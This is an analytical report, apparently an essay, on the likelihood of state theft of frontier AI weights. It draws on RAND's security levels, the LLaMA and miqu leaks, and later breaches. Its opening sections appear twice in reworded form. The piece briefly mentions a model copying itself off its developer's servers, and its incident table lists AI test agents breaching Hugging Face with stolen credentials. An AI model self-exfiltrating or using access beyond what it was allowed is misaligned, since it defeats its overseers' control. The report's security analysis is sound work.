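# How likely is state theft of frontier AI model weights? Evidence from real leaks and forecasting questions

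## What counts as weight theft, and what a base rate is

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weight files and enough suitable chips can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, but researchers, forecasters and members of the US Congress worry that a foreign government, most often China's, will copy them. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights. Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper, who covered his letters, noted that few cases of hostile actors stealing weights are publicly known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

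How likely such a theft is and how soon it would happen are separate questions. A forecaster may think a theft nearly certain by 2035 and still give it only a few per cent in any particular quarter. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, puts a Chinese theft of the leading American model's weights in early 2027.

### What a thief gets, and what he still lacks

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, defines a "frontier" model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. The weights of such a model are the product of nearly everything its developer paid for, from data and chips to research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

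A copy of the weights file contains the same numbers as the original, so it works equally well. RAND names only two other things a thief needs. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The second is the architecture, which is how the numbers fit together, and RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the weights.

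A developer can monitor a paying customer's queries and close the account, but it can't do either to a thief running a copy of the model on machines the developer doesn't control. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, that a thief can also train away the model's refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons work.

A frontier model's weights take up several terabytes. RAND counts this size as a help to the defender because a large transfer is easier to notice, but it helps less than it might seem. Dean assumes a thief would need to transfer two terabytes a month, or about 0.8 megabytes per second, which an ordinary household broadband line can easily carry. The thief's difficulty is reaching the files and keeping the transfer hidden.

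After stealing the weights, a thief mainly lacks chips. Running one copy takes few of them, but serving a market or speeding up a national research programme takes many. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because OpenAI has far more hardware and would undercut it. China is better placed, though AI 2027 puts its share of the world's AI-relevant computing power at only about 12 per cent in mid-2026.

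The thief also doesn't get later versions of the model. In AI 2027, the developer updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, so a stolen copy starts to become outdated immediately. Real models become outdated more slowly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 study, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a rival could train a model as good as the stolen one two years later with an eighth of the computing power.

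A thief who has only the weights lacks what the developer's staff know. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, weights give a thief a working capability immediately, without any research, whereas the methods used to produce them give him the ability to build later models. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could question the model about them. A reader commenting on the post doubts that this would work on current models.

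These gaps affect the probability of theft because they affect the motive. Banerjee argues that if freely downloadable models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, a thief gains little from stealing the weights of a model already on sale. He sees more value in a model that the developer still keeps for internal use, especially one that speeds up AI research. A state that reasons this way might pass up easy targets and wait for such a model, which would make a year without a known theft weaker evidence that the state can't steal weights.

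### Four events that people run together

From here on, a **leak** happens when someone the developer gave access to publishes the weights or passes them on without permission. The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the Mistral leak of 2024 are examples. Developers of "open-weight" models put their weights online for anyone to download, as Smalley (2026) explains in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and this deliberate publication is not a leak.

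**Theft** means that someone with no right to the weights copies them, through an intrusion or with the help of a recruited insider. An employee who hands the weights to a criminal group for money has therefore taken part in a theft, while one who posts them online on his own initiative has leaked them. Other writers distinguish the two differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat any transfer to an unauthorised party as unauthorised acquisition, whatever access the insider had.

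A **state theft** is one that a government carries out or directs, whether or not the public ever learns of it. The method can be identical to a criminal's. If a gang steals the weights on its own initiative and then sells them to a government, that counts as an ordinary theft here because the government didn't direct it, although the strategic result is much the same.

In **distillation**, a developer sends a very large number of prompts to someone else's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model picks up some of the original's behaviour, but its weights are different numbers, not a copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models", which could be mistaken for a reference to stolen files. RAND includes "mimicry" of weights in its subject and lists distillation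 among 38 ways to attack a model, so it uses "theft" more broadly than this report does.

(A model that copied itself off its developer's servers would be a fifth kind of event. Dean forecasts it separately, and it tells us little about what governments do.)

The base rate depends heavily on what counts as theft. RAND knew of one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recall, and it cites LLaMA and Mistral. If no others have leaked since, that makes two leaks in the almost four years since January 2023, or about one every two years. Neither was a theft by a state, which has never happened as far as anyone has shown. If distillation counts, models are taken daily, and counting cases becomes almost pointless. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July 2026 alone,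 according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### Reference classes and base rates

A base rate is how often an event has happened in similar past cases, per year or per case. Those past cases form the reference class. For example, an insurer estimating the chance of a burglary at a particular house first looks at similar houses. If thirty in a thousand had a burglary last year, the base rate is 3 per cent a year. The insurer starts with that figure, then adjusts it for details of the house, such as its locks.

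Deciding which cases are "similar" takes judgement. This matters little for burglaries because there are plenty of them. Removing one doubtful case from the thirty lowers the rate from 3 per cent to 2.9. With only two leaks, removing one halves the rate, and adding one that had been overlooked raises it by half. RAND's "arguably" applies to such a case, so deciding whether a single model was good enough to count can change the answer by a factor of two, before anyone considers espionage.

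The base rate also depends on the denominator. Two leaks in about four years is about 0.5 per year for the whole industry, or 0.05 per developer per year if there are ten developers (a number chosen only for illustration). A company's insurer would want the per-developer rate, but it is close to useless for a national government, since a foreign state needs only one success and can pick the weakest target.

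For state theft there are at least three candidate classes, and I would not expect any argument to settle the choice between them completely.

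## What counts as weight theft, and what a base rate is

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. Researchers, forecasters and members of the US Congress worry that a foreign government, most often China's, will copy them. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters story on his letters, notes that few cases of hostile actors stealing weights have come to light.

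How likely a state is to steal weights and how soon it would do so are separate questions. A forecaster may think a theft is nearly certain by 2035 and still give it only a few per cent chance in any particular quarter. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) puts a Chinese theft of the leading American model's weights in early 2027.

### What thieves get, and what they still lack

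*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. The weights of such a model are the product of nearly everything its developer paid for, including data, chips and research. The study cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

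A copy of the file contains the same numbers as the original, so it works just as well. RAND names only two other things thieves need: computing power to run the model, and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. RAND thinks thieves might infer the architecture from the weights.

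A developer can monitor a paying customer's queries and close the account, but it can't do either to thieves running a stolen copy on machines it doesn't control. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he calls a hastily written blog post, that thieves can also train away the model's refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons work.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which RAND counts as a help to the defender because a large transfer is easier to notice, but that help is limited. Dean uses two terabytes a month as the rate a theft would require. That is about 0.8 megabytes per second, which an ordinary household broadband line can carry. The hard part is reaching the files and keeping the transfer hidden.

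After stealing the weights, thieves mostly lack chips. Running one copy of the model takes relatively few, but serving a market or speeding up a national research programme requires many copies and therefore many more chips. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since OpenAI has far more hardware and would undercut it. China is better placed, though AI 2027 puts its share of the world's AI-relevant computing power at only about 12 per cent in mid-2026.

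Stolen weights also don't include later updates. In AI 2027 the developer updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, so a stolen copy immediately begins to fall behind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 study, reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a rival could match the stolen model two years later by training its own with an eighth of the computing power.

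Stolen weights don't include what the developer's staff know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a weight file gives its holder a working capability immediately, whereas the methods behind it give the capacity to build later models. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could question the model about them. A commenter on the post doubts that this would work on current models.

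These gaps affect the probability of theft because they affect the motive. Banerjee argues that frontier weights are worth little extra if freely downloadable models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. He sees more value in a model that the developer still keeps for internal use, above all one that speeds up AI research. A state that reasons this way might pass over several easy targets and wait, so a year without thefts would be weak evidence about its ability to steal weights.

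### Four events that people run together

A leak happens when someone to whom the developer gave access publishes the weights or passes them on without permission. The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the Mistral leak of 2024 are both examples. Developers of "open-weight" models deliberately put their weights online for anyone to download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), so those releases are not leaks.

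Theft means that someone with no right to the weights copies them, through an intrusion or with the help of a recruited insider. An employee who hands the weights to a criminal group for money has taken part in a theft, while one who posts them online on a whim has leaked them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't make this distinction. They class any insider who transfers protected material to an unauthorised party as acting without authorisation, whatever access that person had.

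A theft counts as state theft if a government carries it out or directs it, whether or not the public ever learns of it. The method can be identical to a criminal's. If a gang steals weights on its own initiative and later sells them to a government, the event is still an ordinary theft because the government did not direct it, although the strategic result is much the same.

In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of prompts to someone else's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model picks up some of the old one's behaviour, but it has different weights, and the developer never copies the originals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models", which a reader could mistake for a claim about stolen weights. RAND itself includes "mimicry" of weights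 in its subject and lists distillation among 38 ways to attack a model.

How often AI models are "taken" depends on which events count. RAND knew of one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recall, and it cites LLaMA and Mistral. If there have been no others, counting both gives two leaks in the not quite four years since January 2023, or about one every two years. Neither was a theft by a state, and nobody has shown that one has happened. Distillation happens daily, so counting incidents is almost pointless. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July 2026 alone, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

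### Reference classes and base rates

A base rate is how often an event has happened in similar past cases, per year or per case. Those past cases form the reference class. For example, an insurer estimating the chance of a burglary at a particular house starts with similar houses. If thirty in a thousand had a burglary last year, the base rate is 3 per cent a year. The insurer then adjusts that figure for details of the house, such as its locks.

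Calculating a base rate requires judging which events are "similar" enough to count. With thirty burglaries, one doubtful case matters little, because removing it only lowers the rate from 3 per cent to 2.9. With two leaks, removing one halves the rate, and adding one that had been overlooked raises it by half. RAND's "arguably" applies to exactly this kind of doubtful case, so a disagreement over whether a single incident belongs on the list can change the rate by a factor of two, even before state espionage is considered.

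The base rate also depends on the denominator. Two leaks in about four years is about 0.5 a year for the whole industry, or 0.05 per developer per year if there are ten developers (a number chosen only for illustration). A company's insurer would want the figure per developer. That figure is close to useless for a government worried about its national lead, because a foreign state needs only one success and can pick the weakest target.

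The narrowest reference class for state theft is past state thefts of frontier weights, and RAND's list contains none. That does not mean the rate is zero. Leaks of leading models do provide a number, but the people who leaked them already had the file. A broader class is break-ins at well-defended organisations. RAND lists several, including at US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, though states were not behind all of them. These cases show that security can fail despite heavy investment, but they don't give a rate because nobody has published a matching record of failed attempts.

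Public counts of incidents are also closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true number. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced intruders who stay in a network long-term, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

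One way to choose a reference class more carefully is to consider the attacker's capability and the target's security. RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop attacks of the same-numbered grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales.

| Attacker grade | Who | Team and time | Budget up to | Matching defence |
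|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | 10 people, several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
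| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

The figures for OC3 describe an outside gang. An insider has far less money and skill but starts with access, and RAND groups both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

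The wording for the defences weakens as the grades rise, from "can likely thwart" at SL1 to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" at SL5. Dean instead counts a company as meeting a level only if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a matching attempt to steal its weights in under two months. That standard is demanding for a single attempt but weaker over many, because a defence that holds 95 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once in twenty independent attempts.

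A leaker needs no operational capacity, because they already hold the file. The frequency of leaks therefore depends largely on how widely developers share their weights and how well they choose the recipients. The chance of state theft depends on whether a developer's defences match the level of the OC4 or OC5 operation attacking them or fall below it.

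## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the Mistral leak of 2024

Both leaks that RAND cites began when a developer sent weights to people outside the company. Meta gave its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and Mistral gave a model to a few customers. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke into either company.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a set of four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered them for noncommercial research only. Academics, industrial laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply, and Meta would decide case by case. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were stricter and, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, let outsiders use their newest models only through a website or a programming interface (API), without giving them the model files.

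It isn't clear how many people had the LLaMA files by early March. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests by that July (Meta, 2023), but it may not have approved them all, and many probably came after the leak made the model famous. The closest guide is OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model that researchers also had to apply for. Meta gave it to 668 of the more than 4,500 people and institutions that asked in the first three months, or about 15 per cent (Meta, 2022). Meta had only a week to process LLaMA applications before the leak, so a few hundred recipients is a reasonable guess.

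On Friday 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan calling himself "llamanon" posted a torrent of LLaMA's weights. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to Thursday evening, Indian time, and traces it to a thread where people tried out chatbots on role-play.

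Someone then submitted the torrent to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a "pull request". Anyone can submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's owners may accept or reject. This one, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", proposed adding the torrent next to the link to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine read it as a dig at the application process.

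Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), told The Verge that he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook's own servers. According to the interview transcript he published, he started the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the pieces that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link, which he believed was the one Meta had sent to the leaker. The link delivered the files at 220 megabytes per second.

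After Presser shared the link publicly, Meta disabled it within two hours, at about 2:43 a.m. US Central time, according to an archived copy of his download page (shawwn, in *llama-dl*). He copied the files to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data. Ninety minutes later his download script worked again, and he assumed that thousands of people went on to use it.

This is Presser's own account, but parts of it have outside support. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, and Meta's lawyers later targeted Presser's page by name. By his figures, the four models totaled 219 gigabytes and he downloaded them all in 19 minutes while the Facebook link worked, so the size of the files did little to protect them.

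Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta. He thought the leaker was an applicant whom Meta had approved and given a personal link, and that Meta could identify the person from its list of links. If he was right, LLaMA was leaked in the sense used here, because the leaker had lawful access. Meta acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the files had come from. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with the official ones, told The Verge that they matched.

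### Takedown requests, and what people built

Meta began sending takedown requests within days. A staff member at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, posted a notice that Meta had asked for a LLaMA page there to be removed (osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*). On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository. GitHub applied the notice to the original and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

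Presser's repository held a short script and a page of explanation, not the weights, so the notice removed only one website's directions to the files. The torrent remained available, as Presser had predicted on that page: "The torrent isn't going anywhere." Meta could withdraw only the copy on its own server, which it had done in two hours.

Within about a week, people were running LLaMA on ordinary hardware, partly by quantising the models, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The largest LLaMA needs about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 65 at 8 bits, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chip. One user reported renting such a chip for $1.50 an hour. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Large language models are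 having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison argued that no earlier open model had been both as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and small enough to run at home.

Not everything that people built on LLaMA depended on the leak. A Stanford University team with approved access built the chatbot Alpaca, probably the best-known offshoot. Alfredo Ortega, a 4chan user whose chatbot others prompted to produce hate speech, said that he had also downloaded LLaMA legitimately.

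The leaked files came without the developer's know-how, as the earlier comparison of weights with methods would suggest, but one outsider, Presser, made up for this in a few days. At first, Twitter users widely agreed that LLaMA was bad. Presser blamed Meta's sample code, which had poor default settings and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. After changing the settings, he judged the output very close to GPT-3's.

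In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how minimal the protections were. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an API instead of sending them the files.

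Fortune (2023) reported in March that Meta would not give up its open research practices after the leak. In July, less than five months after the torrent appeared, Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, free of charge for research and commercial use. A developer about to give away a better model has little reason to work hard to protect the old one, so Meta's failure to contain LLaMA is weak evidence about what a determined developer could do to prevent a leak. Once the weights had leaked, even a determined developer could have done little to contain them.

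### Mistral's "miqu"

On or about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted the link on 4chan the same day. According to Carl Franzen's report for VentureBeat, people worked out the model's origin partly from the prompt format listed on its Hugging Face page (the layout in which it expects a user's text), which matched Mistral's. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, also wondered in public whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

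Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model as a publicity stunt. The idea wasn't absurd, because the company had released its best open model, Mixtral, as a torrent.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral in most early tests. In some it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company kept private. On one benchmark, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better. Enthusiasts ran these tests quickly in the first few days, so the results are a rough guide at best.

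On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had released a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. To start work quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had given away. The main training run had ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

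Mensch's statement is vague about how many people had the model. He spoke of "a few selected customers", which suggests a handful of companies, but he also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". Each customer could have had many employees with access to the files. He does make clear that the leaker did not work for Mistral, which had trained the model and had no direct authority over him.

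The quantised copy was worse than the original but still usable. The "70b" in the name means 70 billion weights, which would fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 at 4 bits. Another user soon published what Labonne called a good unquantised version, but this can only have been a conversion back to the larger format, because nobody can recover the discarded digits from the smaller file. If Mistral supplied the model to its customers in quantised form, as seems likely, the full-precision weights never left the company.

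A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy. It might be a pattern of tiny changes to the weights, or an odd answer that the model gives to one particular prompt. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the owner can also tell whose copy leaked. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked. It may be how the company knew within three days that the leak came from a customer's employee, but Mistral had so few customers that it could also have found out by asking them.

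The watermark did not stop anyone from copying or running the model. At most it could have deterred the leaker, and it didn't. The same is true of Meta's individual download links, which were traceable. The LLaMA leaker carelessly published theirs along with the weights. Traceability deters only people who know about it and fear the developer's response.

Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask for the files to be removed. One user did ask Hugging Face to remove them, in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*. Others replied that they would upload the model again or were already preparing a torrent. Mistral never tried to recall the model, but judging by these replies, an attempt would almost certainly have failed.

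### Were these frontier models?

RAND counts one leaked top model, "arguably two", and supports this with a footnote citing Franzen's article on miqu and The Verge's on LLaMA. The footnote doesn't specify which leak is the arguable one.

LLaMA has a better claim than the leaked Mistral model to having been a frontier model. Meta's paper, *LLaMA*, reports that the 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and that the largest one was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, the best published models from DeepMind and Google. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that, across 20 tasks, LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all of them, Chinchilla on all but one, and PaLM on all but two. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model yet available to the public.

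Still, LLaMA was a text predictor with no training as a chatbot, and OpenAI released GPT-4 later in the same month. OpenAI must already have had a considerably stronger model when Meta published LLaMA, so LLaMA meets RAND's definition of a frontier model only if unannounced models don't count.

The case for calling miqu a frontier model is weaker. GPT-4 had been on sale for more than ten months when miqu appeared, and it was still the best model by most benchmarks. Miqu came close to it on EQ-Bench, a test of how well models judge emotions, but that is a narrow basis for calling a model one of the most capable of its time. Mistral itself called miqu old. The "arguably" therefore most likely refers to miqu, and a strict reader could count no leaked frontier models.

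### What the two leaks are evidence for

The two leaks strongly support the conclusion that a developer can't get its weights back once strangers have them. Meta's lawyers got GitHub to remove 403 repositories, but this didn't affect the torrent. No technical measure in either case disabled or deleted copies that other people had already downloaded.

A stronger claim is that weights leak *quickly* when a developer gives them to *many* outsiders. Only the LLaMA leak supports this, since LLaMA had probably gone to hundreds of recipients and leaked in a week. Miqu went to a few customers and may have taken as long as four months to leak.

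OPT-175B does not fit the stronger claim well. By July 2022, Meta had sent it to 668 institutions and researchers in 49 countries. Eight months later, Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. If that is right, hundreds of outsiders held OPT-175B for months and none of them published it. One plausible reason is that few people could have used it. Presser noted that a model of that size usually needs eight A100 chips, while the largest LLaMA ran on one. ChatGPT had also come out by the time LLaMA leaked, and many more people wanted a model of their own. The chance of a leak depends on public demand for the model as well as the number of recipients.

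Neither leak shows that an intruder can get into a company that keeps its weights in-house. Meta and Mistral sent the files out themselves, so no attacker had to defeat their security. To steal GPT-4 in March 2023, a spy would have needed to get into OpenAI's systems, find the weights and move them out unnoticed. The 4chan user who leaked LLaMA got the weights after filling in a form, so that leak is not evidence of whether such a theft would have worked.

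An opposing reading focuses on the people who leaked the weights. In each case, one willing person was enough. Neither needed any skill (the LLaMA leaker left his own download link in the torrent) and, as far as anyone knows, neither was paid. A company that keeps its weights in-house still has employees who can read them, and a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit only one of them.

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, quantified this worry in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He imagined a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent confident that each one is loyal. The chance that all 50 are loyal is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough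 to be even that confident.

The calculation is right, but its result depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure. The same figure would predict about 13 leaks among the recipients of OPT-175B, but Vice's account implies there were none. Nevo would presumably answer that nobody was offering bribes for OPT-175B, whereas the weights he has in mind are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and attract bribery and extortion. That is a fair answer, but it means his 2 per cent is a judgement about future pressure on employees, which the record of leaks so far can't confirm.

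A closed company can also limit how many people are able to copy the weights, which Meta and Mistral could not do once the files were on other people's machines. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the whole weights file, so a company can let its staff use the model through interfaces that resist copying. How far the opposing reading applies to a closed company therefore depends on how many employees can still copy the weights.

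Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, fits the opposing reading better than LLaMA does. Mistral gave the model to a few chosen recipients and watermarked the copy, but it still leaked. It would be harder to blame this leak on a careless application process.

Both leakers also wanted the files to be public, so the leaks were discovered quickly. LLaMA was public on the day llamanon posted it, and Mistral confirmed the origin of miqu three days after it was published. Both intervals are measured from publication, not from the first unauthorised copy. If the Mistral customer's employee had quietly passed the model to one buyer, there would have been no upload to trace or benchmark scores to question, and Mensch would have had no reason to post about it.

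## Other leaks and breaches at AI companies, and when they became public

Unlike the LLaMA and miqu leakers, a government that stole weights would not publish them. Estimating how many thefts remain hidden therefore requires a wider record that includes break-ins where the intruder took something other than weights. The record also needs to show how long each incident took to become public.

The table lists six more incidents between 2022 and 2026. The delay is the time from the start of each incident to the first public report of it, except for Fireworks AI, where it is counted from the day the company noticed the incident.

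| Date | Company | Material | Route | Who did it | Weights? | Frontier model? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Google | Over 1,000 files on AI chips and data centres | Employee copied files to a private account | Linwei Ding, convicted in 2026 | No | n/a | About 21 months |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Source code and image models | Break-in to code repositories | Unidentified outsiders | Yes | No | A day or two |
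| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details from staff discussions | Break-in to an internal forum | Unidentified; OpenAI believed a private individual | No | n/a | More than a year |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Unknown | Unidentified | Yes | Close to it | Same day |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Internal datasets and credentials | Stolen credentials and unpatched flaws | OpenAI's own test agents | None reported | n/a | 3 to 5 days |
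| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Secrets, datasets, "incomplete models" | Internal credentials | Criminal group | Accessed; copying unconfirmed | Probably not | 3 days for the breach, 34 for the models |

### Incidents that involved weights

The clearest public case of weight theft by intrusion is NovelAI, which sells subscriptions to a service that generates stories and images. In October 2022, within days of NovelAI launching its image generator, outsiders broke into its GitHub account and other repositories. A torrent containing source code and model weights, including those for the image generator, appeared on 4chan. NovelAI confirmed the break-in almost immediately.

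The NovelAI theft is still a poor guide to the theft of a frontier model. NovelAI had made its image models by retraining Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI had published that August, so the thieves gained little beyond a model that was good at drawing anime. NovelAI was also a small start-up without the security budget of a large laboratory. But the case does show that outsiders have taken weights and that they, like careless recipients, may choose to give them away.

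On 22 July 2024, a day before Meta planned to release Llama 3.1 405B, someone uploaded the model's weights to Hugging Face under the name "miqu-2", and a torrent circulated on 4chan. The files totalled about 800 gigabytes. Meta presented the model as a rival to the best closed models of the day, so there is a stronger case for calling it a frontier model than there was for miqu. RAND's study came out two months before the leak, so it doesn't cover the incident.

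Leaving this leak out of the count seems more sensible, because Meta was about to give the same files to anyone who accepted its licence and had presumably begun distributing them to partners preparing for the launch. Companies don't protect files they are about to release as carefully as files they mean to keep secret. This is a judgement about relevance, and someone applying RAND's wording more strictly could fairly include the leak, bringing the number of leaks of leading models to three.

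The Fireworks AI breach is harder to classify. Fireworks runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that an intruder had used internal credentials to get into some customers' accounts, and it published a first notice three days later. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the company had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

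On 9 November, Fireworks acknowledged in an updated notice that the October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. (Secrets are the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another.) 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as unfinished weights belonging to a small number of customers. No report identifies those customers or establishes that the intruder copied the weights rather than only having access to them.

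Unfinished weights are usually copies saved partway through training. A copy saved near the end may work almost as well as the final model, but an early one may be worthless. The ones involved here were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. Notion, for instance, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, according to the company's statement in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Nothing published so far suggests that they included a frontier developer's weights.

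If the intruder did copy the weights, the Fireworks breach was a theft of weights by outsiders, like the NovelAI breach. Investigators hired by Fireworks attributed the attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, not to a state.

### Why most intruders left without weights

In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

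Outsiders cannot check that second belief. Intelligence services have good reason to make their operations look like someone else's work, and OpenAI did not ask the agency best placed to investigate. OpenAI may well have been right about who the hacker was, but the case counts as a breach by an unidentified person, not as evidence that states weren't trying.

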